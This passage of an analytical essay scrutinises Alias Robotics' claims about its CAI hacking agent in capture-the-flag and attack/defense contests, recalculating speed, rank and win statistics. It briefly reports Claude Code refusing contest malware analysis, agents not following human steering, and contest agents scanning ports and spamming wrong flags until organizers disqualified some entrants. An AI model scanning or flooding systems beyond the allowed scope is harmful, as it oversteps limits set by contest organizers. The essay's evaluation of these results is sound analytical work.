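| Teams compared | AI teams (approx.) | Human teams (approx.) | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that attempted a challenge | 120 | 958 | 3.2× |
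| Top 25% | 30 | 240 | 2.84× |
| Top 10% | 12 | 96 | 2.3× |
| Top 5% | 6 | 48 | 1.69× |

This way of averaging gives rarely solved challenges a lot of influence. Suppose that 40 percent of AI teams and 20 percent of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 5 percent and 1 percent solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 5, so the average advantage is 3.5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about 2.1 times the human teams'.

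Another reason the ratio is as high as 3.2 is that more than half of the human teams that tried a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved 27 percent of the challenges and human teams 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7.

The figure for the top 5 percent is the most relevant to claims about elite hackers, but it depends on only about six AI teams. It favors AI because the leading AI teams as a group solved more than the leading human teams, although the best human team beat the best AI team. Hack The Box calls the comparison "controlled", but the teams chose which event to enter, and someone who has built a hacking agent is likely to be more committed than a typical entrant in a large open contest. People also supervised the AI teams, so the comparison is between people with AI agents and people without them.

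The advantage also varied with the task. It was 2.4 on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. By subject, it ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. Forensics had been one of CAI's best categories in the spring comparison with first-blood times, where it was supposedly 938 times faster than people. This discrepancy is another reason to distrust those times.

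### The twentyfold speed claim

Hack The Box compared speed using the median time to solve each challenge. AI teams were about 4.1 times as fast as human teams among the top 5 percent, and about 1.4 times as fast among all teams that solved anything. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* summarizes Hack The Box's report but says AI teams were "marginally slower" across all solving teams. Hack The Box warns readers not to dismiss AI's speed on "aggregate totals alone", so AI may well have looked worse on some overall measure.

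Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim far more in their discussion. They write that human teams needed more than 24 hours to match the 10,517 points CAI had after 64 minutes, and calculate that CAI was about 20 times faster. The paper's conclusion lists "20x velocity advantages over human teams" among its proofs that puzzle contests are obsolete. They also warn industrial companies about attackers working at 20 times human speed.

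Two pages earlier, the same paper's results section attributes the 24 hours to "competitor 0ca", one of the AI entrants, so the calculation includes no human time.

0ca was also not trying to go fast. Working alone with limited money, time and health, 0ca began with a free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which ran on six rented machines and solved eight challenges. 0ca moved to stronger models in stages to avoid wasting money, and tried OpenAI's Codex agent only on the last day, when it solved four more challenges, two of them hard. Afterwards 0ca regretted having been "too cautious initially" and wished the stronger agents had been running in parallel from the start. The twentyfold figure therefore compares a company's well-prepared entry with a rival's deliberately slow start.

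Even so, 0ca placed fifth with 38 flags, only three fewer than CAI. That is a strong result for one person switching between commercially available models, and it suggests that CAI's advantage over a more ambitious entrant might have been small. 0ca's entry also shows how hard it can be to separate human work from AI work. 0ca says the agents solved every challenge without manual intervention, yet describes one phase as "Human-in-the-Loop" and recalls encouraging agents to try something new when they gave up. 0ca published logs of most of these attempts, so others can judge how much the encouragement mattered.

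### The models behind the results

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that alias1 gave CAI an advantage because it did not refuse the work. They gave some of the Dragos challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it repeatedly refused to analyze malware, even when told that the programs were part of a contest. CAI carried out the same tasks. The authors do not say how many refusals there were, and the refusals evidently depended on the task or the setup. At NeuroGrid, 0ca used Sonnet 4.5 through three tools, including Claude Code, to make progress on 12 challenges and complete 11 of them.

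Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that results "across CTF competitions" show CAI performing as well as other leading systems at 2 percent of the cost when Claude Opus 4.5 steps in for alias1 for two calls at a time. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the day after NeuroGrid ended by Hack The Box's dates, and the other four contests were earlier. Unless Alias Robotics had early access, which the paper doesn't mention, CAI cannot have used Opus 4.5 in any of them. CAI may have used another support model at NeuroGrid, but its results there cannot validate the advertised 98 percent saving, which depends on pairing alias1 with Opus 4.5.

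## Attack/defense matches and the claim that puzzle contests are solved

In its five 2025 contests, CAI never had to defend a machine while an opponent attacked it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested that separately in an October 2025 study, where they had CAI play both sides to see whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending.

### CAI against CAI

Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Linux machines in Battlegrounds, Hack The Box's attack/defense service. Each team ran an attacking agent and a defending agent, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders started with administrator access to their own machines, while the attackers had only a network address. Teams could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and 200 for keeping their services running.

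CAI was at its best in a match on a machine called Opera. One team's attacker found that the opponent's website would run a visitor's text as code, and used this to get in. The same team's defender found and fixed that flaw on its own machine. The defender also found a network service that started a Perl program in debugging mode, which an outsider could have used to run commands. It saved a backup, turned off debugging mode and restarted the service without losing any points for downtime. The match still ended in a draw because the attacker never captured a flag.

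Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Captured flags decided only three of the other 11, and the team that kept its services running better won the remaining eight. Defenders often caused their own downtime by changing settings that didn't need fixing, such as those for remote login.

The authors compared success rates over 46 deployments, counting each team in each match as one:

| Outcome | Deployments | Rate | p-value against attack |
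|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| The same, with no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if attack and defense were equally likely to succeed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the value is below 0.05, so only the comparison with simple patching qualifies. That comparison favors the defenders, who worked from inside with full access. Fixing one flaw also doesn't secure a machine that has several.

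### Why the result is not parity

The two stricter comparisons are inconclusive, though Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues read them as "near-parity". Under the strictest definition of defense, the 95 percent confidence interval for the attackers' lead runs from −3.6 to 29.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for defenders to a very large one for attackers. If the true rates were 28.3 and 15.2 percent, a study would need about 150 deployments on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This one had 46 and could not add more because Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds in June 2025.

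The authors treated the 46 deployments as independent and called this a conservative choice. But the two teams in each match faced the same machine, and their results tended to agree. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched a flaw or neither did. The 46 results therefore carry less information than 46 independent ones would.

The defenders' success rate also depends heavily on what counts as a successful defense. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, so the rate is 71.7 percent if preventing intrusion is the only test. Most of those 33 don't count under the strictest definition because the defender had patched nothing or had lost points for downtime.

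Equal rates also wouldn't mean that attackers and defenders are evenly matched outside a contest, because attackers can try again. An attacker with a 28.3 percent chance per attempt would have an 81 percent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. This is one of the standard arguments for an attacker's advantage, and a single 15-minute match can't test it.

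The agents also had human help. They had trouble using netcat, a common networking tool, to take control of a machine remotely, so people steered them toward other methods such as Python, though the agents did not always comply. People also had to redirect defending agents that were working on the wrong things.

In the October paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that they "do not claim" that their findings "generalize to all operational contexts". They keep that sentence in a version with a copyright notice from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but there they call claims of an inherent AI attacker's advantage "empirically unfounded", based on the same data. By February 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues were citing the study as an empirical refutation of those claims.

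### Matches between different models

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran further attack/defense matches, this time with a different model on each side. They used ten machines they had developed themselves and gave the teams 20 minutes. Alias Robotics' alias1 won two matches against GPT-5, tied four and lost four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won three, tied five and lost two.

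They also matched CAI, running on alias1, against four other agent programs on the two easiest machines. They report that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent, but that figure compares CAI's best scores from four matchups with each rival's scores from a single matchup. Their other figures imply a much smaller lead. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each took 42.6 percent of the points in their matchups with CAI, leaving CAI with 57.4 percent, or about 1.3 times as many.

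Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that models know far more about security than they can apply. They report that the models answered most knowledge questions correctly but had a success rate of only 20 to 40 percent in attack/defense play. That suggests the format is hard for AI, but it doesn't show that people would do better, because no people played.

### The argument against puzzle contests

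In December 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues combined this work with CAI's contest results to argue that hacking competitions need a new format. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents now dominate jeopardy-style contests.
2. These contests therefore measure speed and computing resources, not security skill.
3. Attack/defense contests test adaptive reasoning and resilience, abilities that "remain uniquely human, for now".
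4. Organizers should therefore make attack/defense the standard and keep jeopardy puzzles mainly for testing AI systems.

The claim of dominance rests on CAI's five contests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI outperformed 99.04 percent of teams on average, but they use its peak ranks. The table below applies the same calculation to both peak and final ranks, using the team counts they list:

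| Contest | Teams | Peak rank | Share beaten | Final rank | Share beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Human | 163 | 6 | 96.3% | 21 | 87.1% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22 | 99.7% | 859 | 89.4% |
| Dragos | 1,200 | 1 | 99.9% | 6 | 99.5% |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 97.8% | 21 | 96.7% |
| NeuroGrid (AI teams only) | 155 | 1 | 99.4% | 1 | 99.4% |
| Average | | | 98.6% | | 94.4% |

On final ranks, the average is 94.4 percent, or 93.2 percent without NeuroGrid. Final ranks understate CAI's performance because its operators stopped it early in all four contests against people, but peak ranks overstate it.

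Even the peak average is only 98.6 percent with these team counts. Counting all 403 teams registered for AI vs Human would raise it to 99.06 percent, so the published figure is probably based on that count.

CAI was clearly stronger than most entrants, but it never finished first against people and didn't enter the hardest puzzle contests. In April 2025, Anthropic tried Claude on two of those contests, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for the DEF CON hacker conference's contest, and Claude solved nothing in either. About 70 percent of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

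The company's own benchmark results fit poorly with the description of jeopardy contests as a "solved game". In October 2025, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues reported that alias1 solved 31 percent of the puzzles in Cybench, a widely used collection from past contests, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46 percent.

A later comparison also casts doubt on how much CAI's design contributed to its success. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested five agent programs on 33 Cybench puzzles, using the same model for each. In December they had attributed CAI's NeuroGrid lead to "systematic architectural advantage", but in this test two general programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved 15 puzzles each, while CAI solved seven, none at the two hardest levels. This is not the best CAI could do, since they had deliberately chosen a mid-range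 model and CAI had a limit of $10 and 100 steps per run. The best result was 19 puzzles, from four of the programs running together and sharing notes.

### Speed or skill?

Puzzle contests still measured more than speed in 2025, because not every leading team could solve every challenge. At NeuroGrid, the best human team solved four more challenges than the best AI team.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of limits and call it "the last 5% problem". They say the puzzles CAI couldn't solve typically required cultural knowledge, were designed to obstruct automated analysis, or had hidden dependencies between stages. They concede that such puzzles "may preserve some evaluative value". Five percent is an optimistic estimate, since CAI left more than a quarter of the challenges at Pointer Overflow unsolved.

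They also warn that success in contests doesn't guarantee success in real security work, where alerts are ambiguous and opponents adapt. They blame researchers, apparently including themselves, for optimizing agents to capture flags and then celebrating the scores. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own paper, whose title calls CAI "The World's Top AI Agent" for these contests.

Better evidence that puzzle contests had become races arrived in 2026. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, analyzed six years of data from picoCTF, a large student competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. They looked closely at the teams just below the very top, ranked 6th to 50th:

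| Measure | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | 71% | 81% | 100% |
| Points between first and 50th place | 5,150 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Teams ranked 6–50 finishing within 24 hours | 0% | 0% | 18% |

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them. The median time until someone first solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026. Kearns and colleagues could not see who used AI, but they consider AI the most plausible main cause. They argue that the change was too sudden to be ordinary variation. Even first-time participants solved about four times as many hard challenges as first-time participants did in 2021.

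In their data, 84 percent of players who returned for a second competition before AI tools were widely available improved their percentile, compared with 41 percent of those who returned after 2023. The faster solving may hide a drop in learning, but it is also harder to move up when everyone else is improving. picoCTF is a student contest, so its results don't show that AI can solve the puzzles that experts set for each other.

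### Is defending uniquely human?

The October study had no human teams, so it can't support the claim that attack/defense play depends on uniquely human abilities. Anthropic had more relevant evidence from earlier in 2025, when it entered Claude in two rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect networks while human experts attack them. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in the February qualifier and sixth of nine in the March regional round.

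The attackers went easier on Claude in the qualifier, and in the regional round it didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. It failed in ways a person would not. One server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in, and the text-based fish filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of its task. During the qualifier it eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination". Most of the human teams in the regional round still beat it. But Claude finished ahead of 18 human teams in one round and three in the other, so it was already doing some of what Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called uniquely human nine months later.

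The group soon began trying to automate strategic reasoning itself. In January 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues introduced a method called Generative Cut-the-Rope, which works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the agent's log into a map of possible attack routes.
2. An algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of attack and defense strategies that neither side could improve by changing its own.
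3. The system summarizes the result as advice and adds it to the agent's instructions.

The best version gave a team's attacker and defender the same map. On one machine it won 52.4 percent of its matches against unguided agents and lost 28.6 percent. The authors round this to "roughly 2:1". Those percentages fit 11 wins and six losses in 21 matches. If those are the actual counts, a lead this large could easily be luck. Both machines in these experiments were the easiest in CAIBench, and the AI agents again played only against other AI agents.

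### From contests to superintelligence

In December, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warned against confusing contest wins with "cybersecurity superintelligence". In February 2026, he and colleagues defined the term as AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually all security disciplines and industries under real-world conditions. They presented CAI as the second of three steps toward it, after PentestGPT and before the game-theoretic agents.

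Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors concede that CAI "matched or exceeded human speed, but not human strategic reasoning". This fits the contest record better than the word "dominance", which they use in the same passage. But they also say that the game-theoretic agents show "reasoning capabilities that exceed humans". They cite attack/defense matches between AI agents, which can't show that the agents reason better than humans. They also state that true autonomy "remains out of scope in real-world incident response". Fifteen of the 17 authors work for Alias Robotics, yet the paper declares no competing interests.

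### How organizers have responded

Organizers have so far found ways to adapt without abandoning puzzles. According to Kearns and colleagues, some contest platforms now let organizers allow or restrict AI. At picoCTF, some participants' agents scanned for open network ports and submitted wrong flags faster than a person could, and the organizers disqualified some of those involved. Kearns and colleagues want to keep the platform but change what it teaches, so that students learn to understand, check and restrain automated solutions.

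Hack The Box allows AI agents to play alongside people. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had registered AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solution came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours in 2024. The challenges and entrants also changed, so Hack The Box can't say how much of this was due to AI.

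The results also don't show that agents put those teams at the top, since strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them. The registered agents made up 2.7 percent of accounts and earned 4.6 percent of the points. AI's total contribution may have been larger, because people could also have used it from their own accounts.
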